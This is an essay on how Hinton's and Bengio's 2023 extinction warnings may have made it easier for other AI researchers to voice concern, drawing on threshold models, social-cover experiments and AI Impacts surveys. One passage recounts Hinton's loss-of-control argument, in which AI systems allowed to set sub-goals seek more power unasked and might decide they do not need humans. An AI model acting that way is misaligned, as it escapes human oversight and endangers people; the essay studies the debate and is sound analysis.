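# The 2023 extinction warnings by deep-learning pioneers and their effect on other researchers' willingness to speak

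## What happened in 2023, and why might it have mattered to other researchers?

In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern artificial intelligence, began to warn publicly that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A few philosophers and safety researchers had argued for years that people might lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, but many of the people who built AI systems regarded this as science fiction or a problem for a later century. The 2023 warnings came from leaders of the field. Hinton left his job at Google as he began to speak out, and by the end of May more than 350 researchers, engineers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

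### The three laureates

Deep learning is a way of making software in which a neural network learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A neural network is a large web of simple numerical units with adjustable connections, and "deep" refers to the many layers of units between the input and the output. Chatbots, image recognition and machine translation all now work this way.

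The Association for Computing Machinery gave its 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, to Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun for the breakthroughs that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing (ACM, 2019). Bengio was then a professor at the University of Montreal and scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto, and LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook, now Meta. The three had known one another for over thirty years.

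Other researchers had reason to listen to Hinton and Bengio, partly because their work was so widely used. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes them as the two most cited computer scientists, and Bengio also co-wrote the standard textbook on deep learning. Hinton had also taken up neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. On WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Joshua Rothman of the New Yorker said Hinton was important because he kept working on the technology when nobody thought it would work, and then it did. In 2012 Hinton and two students in Toronto built a network that learned to recognise objects in photographs, and Google paid $44 million for the company the three had started. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, became chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

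A senior researcher could tell a doctoral student who worried about extinction that she did not understand the systems, but it is much harder to say that to Hinton. People who already worried about AI quickly recognized this. In *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, an online discussion from the time, one commenter urged those working on AI alignment to contact him now that he had "suddenly become the most high profile and credible" public voice on the subject.

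But the third laureate, LeCun, thought the apocalyptic warnings were overblown, so anyone who wanted to dismiss them could also cite a Turing Award winner.

### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) said that concern about such models had grown since then. Most of the worries she listed were ordinary: misinformation, bias, copyright and plagiarism. In mid-March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4, a stronger model. According to CNN, people used it in early tests and a company demonstration to draft lawsuits, pass standardised exams and build a working website from a hand-drawn sketch.

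About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The institute, a nonprofit backed by Elon Musk, had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Musk signed the letter, and Bengio was first on the institute's list of prominent signers. The letter is dated 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* dates Bengio's signature to 29 March.

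Most of the letter concerns a race between laboratories and the absence of planning, so it would be a stretch to call it an extinction warning. The signers came nearest to extinction when they asked whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Bengio explained his decision to sign in milder terms in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he wanted to alert the public and give governments time to build protections, and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year before.

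A second letter about the risks of AI came out within days of the first. Cade Metz of the New York Times counted 19 signers, all current or former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society then about 40 years old. They included Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft, which was putting OpenAI's technology into its products. So some very established people had spoken about the risks before Hinton resigned.

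Hinton signed neither letter. He told Metz that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. He also disagreed with the request for a pause. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said that AI would bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term, and that if everybody in the United States stopped, "China would just get a big lead". This is hard to reconcile with his statement to Metz that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. Perhaps he thought a halt was desirable but impossible. Since he disagreed with the request, his absence from the pause letter is poor evidence that Google was keeping him quiet.

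In March 2023, while Geoffrey Hinton still worked at Google, an interviewer asked him whether AI might wipe out humanity, and he answered, "It's not inconceivable." Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* and other news reports included the remark after he resigned.

### Hinton leaves Google

Metz broke the news of Hinton's resignation from Google on 1 May 2023, having interviewed him at his home in Toronto the week before. Hinton had given notice in April. On the Thursday before the story ran, he spoke by telephone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, but he would not discuss the conversation. Metz wrote that Hinton had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that a part of him now regretted his life's work. Hinton consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else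 would have."

He also told Metz that he had long thought machines more intelligent than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so. As recently as 2021, in a commencement address to the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, he had called the prospect of robots taking over "a very long way off" and said that autonomous weapons frightened him much more.

Hinton corrected the article on the day it appeared. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google to speak about AI's dangers* (2023) reproduces his tweet in full. He wrote that Metz had implied he left in order to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had "acted very responsibly". Hinton was describing a conflict of interest, not a grievance. While Google paid him, anything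 he said about AI was also a statement about Google's business, and he would have had to weigh it as such. He was blunter with MIT Technology Review, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*, saying that he wanted to talk about safety without worrying about Google's business, and "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that."

The same conflict affected his praise for Google. He told the BBC that he wanted to compliment the company, and that his compliments were "more credible if I don't work for Google". Listeners discount what employees say in their employer's favour.

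Hinton gave up less by leaving Google than the first headlines suggested. He was 75 and had worked there half time for ten years. He told the BBC in the same week that "it's time to retire", and in an oral history for the University of Edinburgh he said that he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn. He gave the clearest account later, in an interview with Zhao (2025), where he said that he had always planned to retire at 75 and did not leave just to speak freely, but that he timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the New York Times on 1 May. His 2023 statements and the later ones are reasonably consistent if he was retiring anyway and chose the date so that he could give a warning.

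Colleagues who read the news in May 2023 mostly got the stronger version, in which a famous man resigned in order to speak. A researcher could conclude that extinction must be a respectable worry if Hinton had it, or that speaking about it properly meant leaving, since even Hinton felt he had to. The second conclusion would discourage a younger employee at the same company who needed the salary, but it was probably too gloomy. Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, all researchers at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, are listed with their affiliations among the prominent signers of the pause letter. The restraint Hinton described seems to have been largely self-imposed, because the press would read a vice president's words as a judgment on the firm.

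### Which of the dangers was extinction?

Hinton named several dangers that week, and newspapers tended not to distinguish between them. The dangers differ in who does the harm and how bad it could get.

His most immediate concern was misinformation, followed by job losses, and neither was a claim that people would die. He expected false photographs, videos and text to fill the internet until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". He also thought that chatbots, which in 2023 mostly helped human workers, might replace paralegals, personal assistants, translators and others who do routine work.

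Hinton also warned of what he called bad actors, people who would use AI to manipulate elections or start violence. He had long been horrified by autonomous weapons, which he called "robot soldiers", and had left the United States for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. Bad actors could do enormous harm with AI, but the AI would be doing what they wanted.

Loss of control is the danger that leads to extinction. Hinton gave two reasons to fear it. First, he expected machines to overtake people, because identical copies of a digital network can each learn something different and then share it with all the others at once, which people cannot do. He compared this to 10,000 people who each know a thing as soon as any one of them has learned it. Second, networks often pick up behaviour from their training data that their makers did not expect, and companies were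 starting to let them write and run computer code. If a system is allowed to set its own sub-goals, the intermediate steps towards its task, then getting more power is a useful step towards almost any task. The example he gave the BBC combined loss of control with deliberate misuse. A bad actor such as Vladimir Putin gives robots the ability to make sub-goals, and the robots arrive at "I need to get more power" without anyone having asked for it.

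In a 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton distinguished the risks of people misusing AI, which he said were most of the risks and all of the short-term ones, from the risk that AI becomes very capable and decides it does not need us. He said he talked mainly about the second because so many people doubted it was real. In his Edinburgh account, he similarly said that others already recognised the other risks, while many dismissed the existential threat as science fiction because they thought the models were "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns in text without understanding it.

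A colleague who followed the story for a week would have heard much more about extinction than one who read only Metz's article. That article gives the threat to humanity a single paragraph, well after misinformation and jobs, and the phrase "threat to humanity" is Metz's own. Two days later, at a conference that MIT Sloan reported on, Hinton said "I'm sounding the alarm" and spoke of an existential threat that was relatively near. Fortune (2023) reported his remark that machines would become much more intelligent than people, followed by the question "How do we survive that?" In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) wrote in the Spectator that Hinton now believed AI could wipe out humanity and had been unable to sleep for months.

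### The last two days of May

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention misinformation or jobs, and it did not call for a pause or any other policy. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told him that the organisers had kept it short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks and remedies. Hinton, who had told the BBC that development should not stop, could sign this statement, and he was among the first people the organisers showed it to. His name is first on the list, followed by Bengio's. Neither LeCun nor any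 other leader at Meta signed.

This was the first text that spring that used the word "extinction" and was signed by both pioneers. If the subject is extinction rather than AI risk in general, it is a better starting date for Bengio than the pause letter.

The next day the BBC published an interview with him under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*. Bengio said he worried about militaries, terrorists or "somebody very angry, psychotic" getting hold of powerful systems, and that systems smarter than people would be hard to stop. He wanted governments to register and audit the companies that built them. Other outlets picked up the personal angle within hours, including Fortune, which published *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets over his life's work* (Pringle, 2023) the same morning.

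Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had never made the statement in the BBC's headline. He had said the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside", especially for someone who had built a career and an identity on bringing something useful to the world. The BBC's article does quote him as saying "You could say I feel lost", and then that you have to keep going and encourage others to think with you. So the word appears to be his, but the BBC appears to have applied it to his life's work. The BBC also reported that Hinton had signed the same warnings as Bengio, but Hinton had signed the extinction statement and not the pause letter.

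Hinton and Bengio both corrected journalists who had made their stories more dramatic, Hinton on the day of the article and Bengio in a later post on his own website. Other researchers could see that one risk of speaking out is that the press may report a careful statement about extinction in a cruder form.

### Why a colleague might have cared

In a hypothetical computer science department of thirty researchers, twelve worry that AI could cause extinction, but none of them has ever raised it in a seminar. A few terms from social science help describe what may be happening.

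A reputational cost is the loss of standing, jobs, funding or collaborators that a person expects from stating a view. An assistant professor, for example, might leave extinction out of her talks and papers because she thinks the colleagues who will vote on her tenure would take her for a crank. Her worry is a latent concern, one she will discuss over a drink but does not express in public. If eleven others in her building share the worry and also keep quiet, each of the twelve may guess that at most two or three people there are worried. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and each wrongly believes that few others do.

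Telling everyone the true number does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the head of department writes to each of the thirty separately and tells them the number is twelve. Everybody now knows it, but nobody can be sure that the others do. A show of hands at a staff meeting creates common knowledge, because everyone sees the hands and sees everyone else looking at them. Everyone then knows the number, knows that the others know it, and so on.

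People also differ in their threshold, which is how much visible support they need from others before voicing a view. A postdoc who will sign a letter once five colleagues have signed it has a threshold of five. People with low thresholds speak when few or no peers have, because they risk little by speaking or care a lot about the matter. In the department, this might be the emeritus professor, who has a pension and no grants to renew, and who signs the sheet while it is still blank. Hinton, who was 75 and leaving a half-time job, roughly fits that description, and fits it better than Bengio, who still ran a large institute.

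The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in its preamble that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it aims to create common knowledge of how many experts take those risks seriously. Hendrycks told Roose that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many people would express concern in private. He was claiming that the field had both latent concern and pluralistic ignorance, and he was collecting signatures for the statement, which gave him reason to believe it.

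A department may also be quiet about the risk because most people in it are not worried. Metz reported that many of Hinton's students and colleagues called the threat hypothetical. If they meant it, they had no unspoken concern that a famous scientist's statement could encourage them to voice, though it might persuade some of them. By May 2023, every researcher had also been able to try ChatGPT for six months. Some would have changed their minds, and perhaps spoken, even if Hinton had retired without a word and Bengio had signed nothing.

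By warning about extinction, two scientists as famous as Hinton and Bengio may have made it less risky for other researchers to do the same. Before 2023, a researcher who brought up extinction risked sounding like someone who did not know how the systems worked. From May 2023 onwards, she could answer that Hinton and Bengio were worried too.

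## How can one respected person's statement make it cheaper for others to speak?

The warnings from Hinton and Bengio could lead a worried researcher to speak if their support was all she needed, or if enough people around her needed less support and spoke first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this process mathematically in the 1970s, with riots as his main example.

### A crowd of 100 people

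Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

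If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one. The other 99 people are the same, and the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second.

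In general, r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t and F(x) is the share with a threshold of x or less. If 60% are rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is the share of people whose thresholds are 60% or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached is already rioting.

Small differences matter in less contrived crowds too. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people riot when the standard deviation is below roughly 12.2, but nearly 100 riot once it passes that point. He also considered a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of those crowds contain nobody who will start a riot, and another 14% contain one instigator but nobody who will follow him. So about half the crowds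 have, by chance, no riot or only one rioter. If academic departments work at all like this, researchers in a silent department may be as worried as those in an outspoken one.

Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs, so it doesn't measure how strongly that person feels. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for going on strike than teachers with it. Similarly, a postdoc who needs ten others to speak first may be more frightened of AI than a professor who needs two.

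### What people think and what they say

Granovetter took people's preferences as given. The economist Timur Kuran, best known for *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), distinguished between private and public preferences. A person's private preference is the one she would express if nobody could find out, and her public preference is the one she conveys to other people. She may convey a different preference from her real one if she expects to be punished for it. Kuran called this preference falsification.

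American arguments about policing show that people can be afraid to state something close to the majority view of their own party. In an October 2021 Pew survey, only 25% of Democrats supported spending less on the police in their area. Yet 80% of the Democrats surveyed in *Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2023) expected a significant or strong backlash if they opposed "defunding the police" on social media.

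Under Kuran's distinction, a person's threshold for speaking can fall for two reasons. She may become more worried in private, so that silence bothers her more, or her worry may stay the same while voicing it becomes less risky. An afternoon with GPT-4 could plausibly make her more worried. Hinton's statement might have either effect, but the claim that the pioneers lowered the reputational risk is only about the second.

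### Giving some speakers more weight

In the basic model one rioter counts as much as another. Granovetter relaxed this by letting friends count double. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting and a man has a threshold of 50%. He stays out. But if he knows 20 of the people there, and 15 of those are rioting, he weighs the crowd as 63 rioters out of 120, which is 52.5%, and he joins. (Friendship can stop a riot as well. When Granovetter's team simulated his original crowd with friendships added, the most common outcome under most settings was a single rioter instead of 100.)

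A famous scientist can be treated the same way. In an invented example, nine worried researchers each have a weight of 1, and their thresholds are 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. If an ordinary colleague with a weight of 1 speaks first, nobody follows, because the lowest threshold is 3.

Suppose instead that the first mover has a weight of 3. The two researchers with thresholds of 3 speak, which raises visible support to 5. The researchers with thresholds of 4 and 5 then speak, raising it to 7. The one with a threshold of 6 speaks next, followed by the one with a threshold of 8, which brings support to 9. The cascade stops there because the next person needs 10. Of the six researchers who followed the first mover, four needed their colleagues' support as well as the first mover's.

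This result is fragile in the same way as the riot. Raise both thresholds of 3 to 4, and the speaker with weight 3 moves nobody at all. (Raise only one of them, and six people still speak.)

If the release of ChatGPT lowers everyone's threshold by 2 among the original nine, and an ordinary colleague with a weight of 1 speaks, the same six people follow him in the same order.

| Thresholds of the nine | First mover's weight | How many follow |
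|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 3 | 6 |
| 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 1 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 3 | 8 |

The two results match because a person speaks when visible support reaches her threshold, so lowering every threshold by 2 has the same effect as adding 2 to the first mover's weight. Someone who knew only who spoke and in what order could not distinguish a laureate's influence from a common shock without other evidence, such as the dates or what the speakers had been thinking beforehand.

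In the last row, ChatGPT has already lowered the thresholds when a laureate speaks, and eight people follow instead of six. The laureate brought in two of them if an ordinary colleague would otherwise have gone first, but all eight if nobody would have, since even after the shock somebody has to start. The laureate's effect therefore depends on what else had happened and on who was about to speak anyway. I expect most arguments about 2023 to be about this more than about whether Hinton mattered at all.

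### An ally in the room

A weight of 3 shows only that a listener counts one person three times, not why she should. She might have several quite different reasons.

A researcher may be willing to speak if she isn't the only one. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch studied social pressure to conform, work he described in Scientific American's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). He put one student in a group of people who were secretly working for him and asked each of them to say aloud which of several lines matched another in length. According to FORRT's *Conformity*, an open teaching resource, students went along with the group's wrong answers 32% of the time, and 75% of them did so at least once.

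Conformity fell sharply when Asch had one other person in the group give the correct answer. FORRT reports a fall to 5%, while Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) gives a quarter of the usual rate, which would be about 8%. The summaries may differ because Asch ran several versions of the experiment. Making the majority larger than three hardly changed the results. Students also became more independent when a partner disagreed with the group but was wrong too. A partner apparently doesn't have to be right, or famous, as long as the group is no longer unanimous.

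There are two problems with applying Asch's finding about allies to AI. Asch's students could see the lines, so an ally only had to free them to report what they saw, whereas nobody can see the probability of extinction. The ally was also in the room. If a student raises extinction in a seminar and eleven people laugh, Hinton isn't there to back her up. His statement might still help by emboldening a professor who is there, but then the professor is acting as the ally.

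### Cover for a view that looks bad

A respected speaker can also give people an excuse for voicing an unpopular view. Suppose a Democrat opposes defunding the police. Her friends may take this as a sign of prejudice. If she can point to a criminologist's evidence, they have another explanation for her view, and she faces less criticism for it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this "social cover", and they found a way to separate its effect from that of persuasion.

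The researchers recruited Democrats and independents in October 2021 and had them all read a Washington Post article by a Princeton professor, who argued that more policing reduces violent crime. They asked those who then agreed to join a campaign against defunding the police to schedule a tweet about it from their own accounts. Every tweet linked to the article, but half stated that the person had seen it before joining the campaign and half that they had seen it after. Both statements were true because the researchers showed everyone the article twice. Only the "before" version let readers suppose that the article had changed the person's mind.

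The share of people who agreed to schedule the tweet was 55% with "after" and 66% with "before". These figures pool the original 523 people with 535 more from a replication a year later, which found a similar effect. The researchers never posted the tweets. They had told people that the tweets would go out once they had surveyed every US county, and they deliberately recruited fewer people than there are counties.

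To check whether "after" just sounds odd, the researchers repeated the design with two causes that people can support at little social risk, saving the Amazon rainforest and abolishing daylight saving time. The wording made no significant difference for either.

Cover also made people slightly less likely to punish a tweet's author. In a second experiment, 1,040 people each saw one of the tweets and could deny its author a $1 bonus, at no cost to themselves. When the tweet had no cover, 47% did so, compared with 40% when it had a Princeton professor's backing.

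In the model behind these experiments, a person speaks if the satisfaction of stating her view exceeds the social penalty, S = γ(T − t̄). Here T is how extreme the audience takes someone who speaks to be, t̄ is how extreme the average person is, and γ is how heavily the difference counts against her. If only people with extreme views say they fear AI, T is high, and a moderate who says so will be taken for one of them. When a credible reason to worry becomes public, it gives some moderates an excuse to speak, so speakers look less extreme on average. T then falls, which reduces the penalty and leads more moderates to speak.

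The audience only has to find it plausible that the reason convinced the speaker, even if it doesn't convince them. A hiring committee could think Hinton was completely wrong about extinction and still accept that a sensible person might have listened to him.

But the source has to be one that sensible people listen to. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that citing a source only extremists read does not protect the speaker and may even backfire. When they removed the professor's credentials and the phrase about strong scientific evidence from the tweet, the effect on people's stated willingness to post fell from 11 percentage points to 5. Their sample was too small to show that the drop was real, but it is what one would expect. It suggests why a researcher might have got little protection from citing a safety forum in 2021 and more from citing a Turing laureate in 2023.

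I think this mechanism fits what Hinton and Bengio could have done best of those in this section, and it has the cleanest experimental support. But the subjects were American social media users talking about politics, and it's unclear how large the effect would be among scientists judging one another's competence. Conservatives responded to cover as well. A clip of the television host Tucker Carlson raised their willingness to tweet in favour of deporting illegal Mexican immigrants by 17 percentage points, from 47%. So cover helps views spread whether or not they are true.

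### A complaint from someone who was not expected to complain

If a campaigner who has warned about AI for twenty years signs another open letter, people learn little, because he would have signed it anyway. If a man who spent fifty years building neural networks signs it, people may wonder what he has noticed.

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann applied this kind of reasoning to the fall of East Germany. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (2011, first published in 1994), she studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, and interpreted them as a cascade that made public some of what people had privately known about the regime. In her theory, observers discount extremists, who protest regardless of what they know, and pay attention to moderates, who march only when they have reason to. Observers change their minds when turnout differs from what they expected.

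The speed of the 1989 protests in East Germany makes this plausible. Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that the regime violently put down a revolt of 500,000 people in 1953, and that there were no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years. Then people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row, starting on 25 September 1989. More than 300,000 came on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

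It is harder to establish why each person marched. In late 1990 the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two co-authors surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents about the protests of autumn 1989, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Opp took this to mean that protesters overestimated their influence. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, and she doubted they would have given the same answers after a failure. Opp replied that the surveys reveal more about the protesters' attitudes than her formal model does, because the model makes unrealistic assumptions and lacks data. I think he is right about the model, but his reply doesn't answer her point about hindsight. The same problem affects a researcher's explanation in 2025 that Hinton gave her the courage to speak in 2023.

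Hinton fits the description of someone nobody expected to complain, since as late as 2021 he had called a robot takeover a very long way off. But Lohmann's citizens learned from huge numbers of moderates turning out, and Hinton was one man. Other researchers could read the same papers and use the same chatbots. His statement would carry more information if he had seen something at Google that they hadn't. One commenter in the online discussion *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* raised this possibility, but only as a guess.

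### Knowing that everyone else has heard

A public warning creates common knowledge, meaning that researchers know their colleagues have heard it too. If Hinton had instead telephoned his worried colleagues one by one, each would have been unsure what the others knew.

Michael Chwe, a political scientist and game theorist, built a theory of public events on this difference. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), he argued that ceremonies help people act together partly because everyone present can see that everyone else is watching. Some of his evidence came from television advertising. Companies selling products that people want more when others have them, such as computers, tended to advertise on the most popular programmes and paid more per viewer to do so. This evidence is suggestive, but the advertisers could have had other reasons for paying more.

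A calculation in Lohmann's 1997 essay shows how much people's willingness to revolt can depend on what they expect of each other. Ten people live under a regime that falls if at least three of them revolt. Each would gain 1 from its fall, and each has a private cost of revolting between 0 and 1. A person revolts if the chance that she will tip the balance is greater than her cost. With the same costs and benefits, there are three stable sets of expectations. In one, nobody revolts, because nobody expects anyone else to and no single person could make a difference. In another, each person revolts with a probability of about 3.6%, and in the third, about 28%. Lohmann was making a different point, about Opp's theory, but her example also suggests that a public statement could change what people expect of one another without changing what any of them wants.

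The model in *Justifying Dissent* separates private from public information more directly. Bursztyn and colleagues compare a person whose only reason to dissent is her own leanings, a person who has heard a good reason without her audience knowing it, and a person whose audience knows she has heard it. The private reason makes her more likely to speak because it persuades her, but she faces the same social penalty as before. The penalty falls only when her audience knows she has heard the reason. They add that a prominent figure can make a reason so widely known that people can claim to have come across it without seeking it out. A front-page story in the New York Times comes close to this, so a computer scientist who mentioned Hinton's warning in May 2023 did not have to explain how she had heard of it.

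### "The risk is real" and "worrying about it is not silly"

Many people cite Hinton without claiming that he is right. When he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, someone whose own views he had barely changed started the discussion *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* to find out why others cared so much. One commenter answered that his concern was better evidence that worrying isn't silly than that it is correct, citing his technical knowledge, his apparent sanity and his lack of any obvious stake in frightening people, apart perhaps from some Google shares. Another thought Hinton mattered only because he refuted the claim that no serious person in the field was concerned.

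Hinton's statement could have made it safer for his colleagues to speak even if it barely changed their beliefs. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. She has already read the arguments, so learning that Hinton agrees moves her to perhaps 11%. But her head of department, who used to think that anyone who said 10% was a crank, now thinks it is an eccentric view that some good people hold, so she risks less by speaking. By contrast, Hinton's opinion might persuade a graduate student who had never thought about the question that the risk is real.

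When other researchers speak up after Hinton, their statements are stronger evidence about the risk if they had reached their views independently. Six researchers who had each worked out the danger for themselves and kept quiet would be revealing six judgements, but if they believed in it because Hinton did, their statements would amount to something like one. Readers can't tell which happened from a list of signatures alone.

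### Why famous people seldom start large cascades

Having a famous person speak first may matter less than having enough connected people who are ready to follow. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) simulated networks in which each person had a threshold for changing and a random set of others to influence. Each simulation activated one person and counted how many followed, so that cascades started by people in the top 10% for influence could be compared with those started by average people. Under most of the conditions tested, the influential people were only modestly more important. Large cascades needed a critical mass of people who would move after seeing just one contact move, with enough links among them to carry the change through the network. An ordinary person could often start a large cascade if that mass existed, but without it even an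 influential person reached only those nearby.

This agrees with the example of nine researchers above, where a speaker of weight 3 failed to start a cascade once both thresholds of 3 had become 4. But the result can't be applied directly to Hinton, because Watts and Dodds studied people who are influential among those they know, and explicitly set aside media figures such as Oprah Winfrey. In their basic model, influential people are also rarely many times more influential than average, whereas Hinton, speaking in the New York Times, reached nearly everyone in his field at once. Watts and Dodds also describe their models as neither realistic nor exhaustive. I think the result still suggests that the audience matters at least as much as the speaker. If Hinton started a cascade, some people must already have been close to speaking.

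A laureate who rejects the warning can also cancel the effect of one who supports it. If the nine researchers subtract the weight of prominent opponents, a laureate who counts for 3 in favour and another who counts for 3 against add up to zero, and none of the nine speaks out.

A doctoral student may not have the same freedom to speak as a laureate. When Hinton warned about extinction and came to no harm, his colleagues learned that a retiring Turing laureate could do it safely, which they might have guessed. The student still needs references, a postdoc and eventually a vote on her tenure. Citing Hinton protects her against the charge that only ignorant people worry about extinction. It doesn't help if her supervisor thinks the subject is a waste of her time, or if a company she hopes to work for would prefer her to keep quiet. She might learn more from an assistant professor a few years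 ahead of her who raises the subject and then gets tenure, even though he would count for only 1 in the example.

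## Were AI researchers holding back concern before 2023?

Hinton could embolden only people who already had concerns, like the nine researchers in the example above. He could have started a cascade among real AI researchers only if enough of them were already worried in 2022.

There is fairly good evidence that, before 2023, many researchers thought AI had a serious chance of causing human extinction. The evidence that they kept quiet about this, and did so out of fear, is much weaker and comes mostly from a few people's recollections.

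### Four surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues, rather than picking experts. It started with two conferences and has used six conferences and journals since 2023.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports a survey that 352 researchers answered in 2016. They were asked to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability was 5% for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 20% for the best.

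"Extremely bad" could mean many things, so in 2022 and 2023 the team also asked more directly about extinction. These questions included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which would cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the two years, and each question was worded the same way both times.

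| What researchers estimated | 2022: answers | Mean | Median | 2023: answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 149 | 15.7% | 5% | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 162 | 20.5% | 10% | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | | | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
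| Chance that the long-run impact of machines better than people at every task is "extremely bad" | 559 | 14% | 5% | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

The two surveys ran from June to August 2022 and in October 2023, according to the 2025 journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Between them came the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. Respondents gave almost the same answers in both surveys, which makes it hard to argue that the pioneers changed many researchers' private views.

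The comparison is inexact because only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, and their answers varied widely. The data are consistent with anything from a rise of about four points in the true mean between the surveys to a fall of about three. The 2023 survey also drew on more venues, though Grace and her co-authors found that authors from the old and new venues had similar opinions. In 2022, many more people answered the "extremely bad" question than the extinction question. The mean answer to the "extremely bad" question fell between the surveys, and the share of people who put at least 10% on that outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

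The 2022 figures matter most for judging latent concern. If 48% of the 559 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, then about 270 published researchers held that view months before the first famous warning. They were a minority of respondents, but there could have been enough of them for a cascade of researchers speaking out.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

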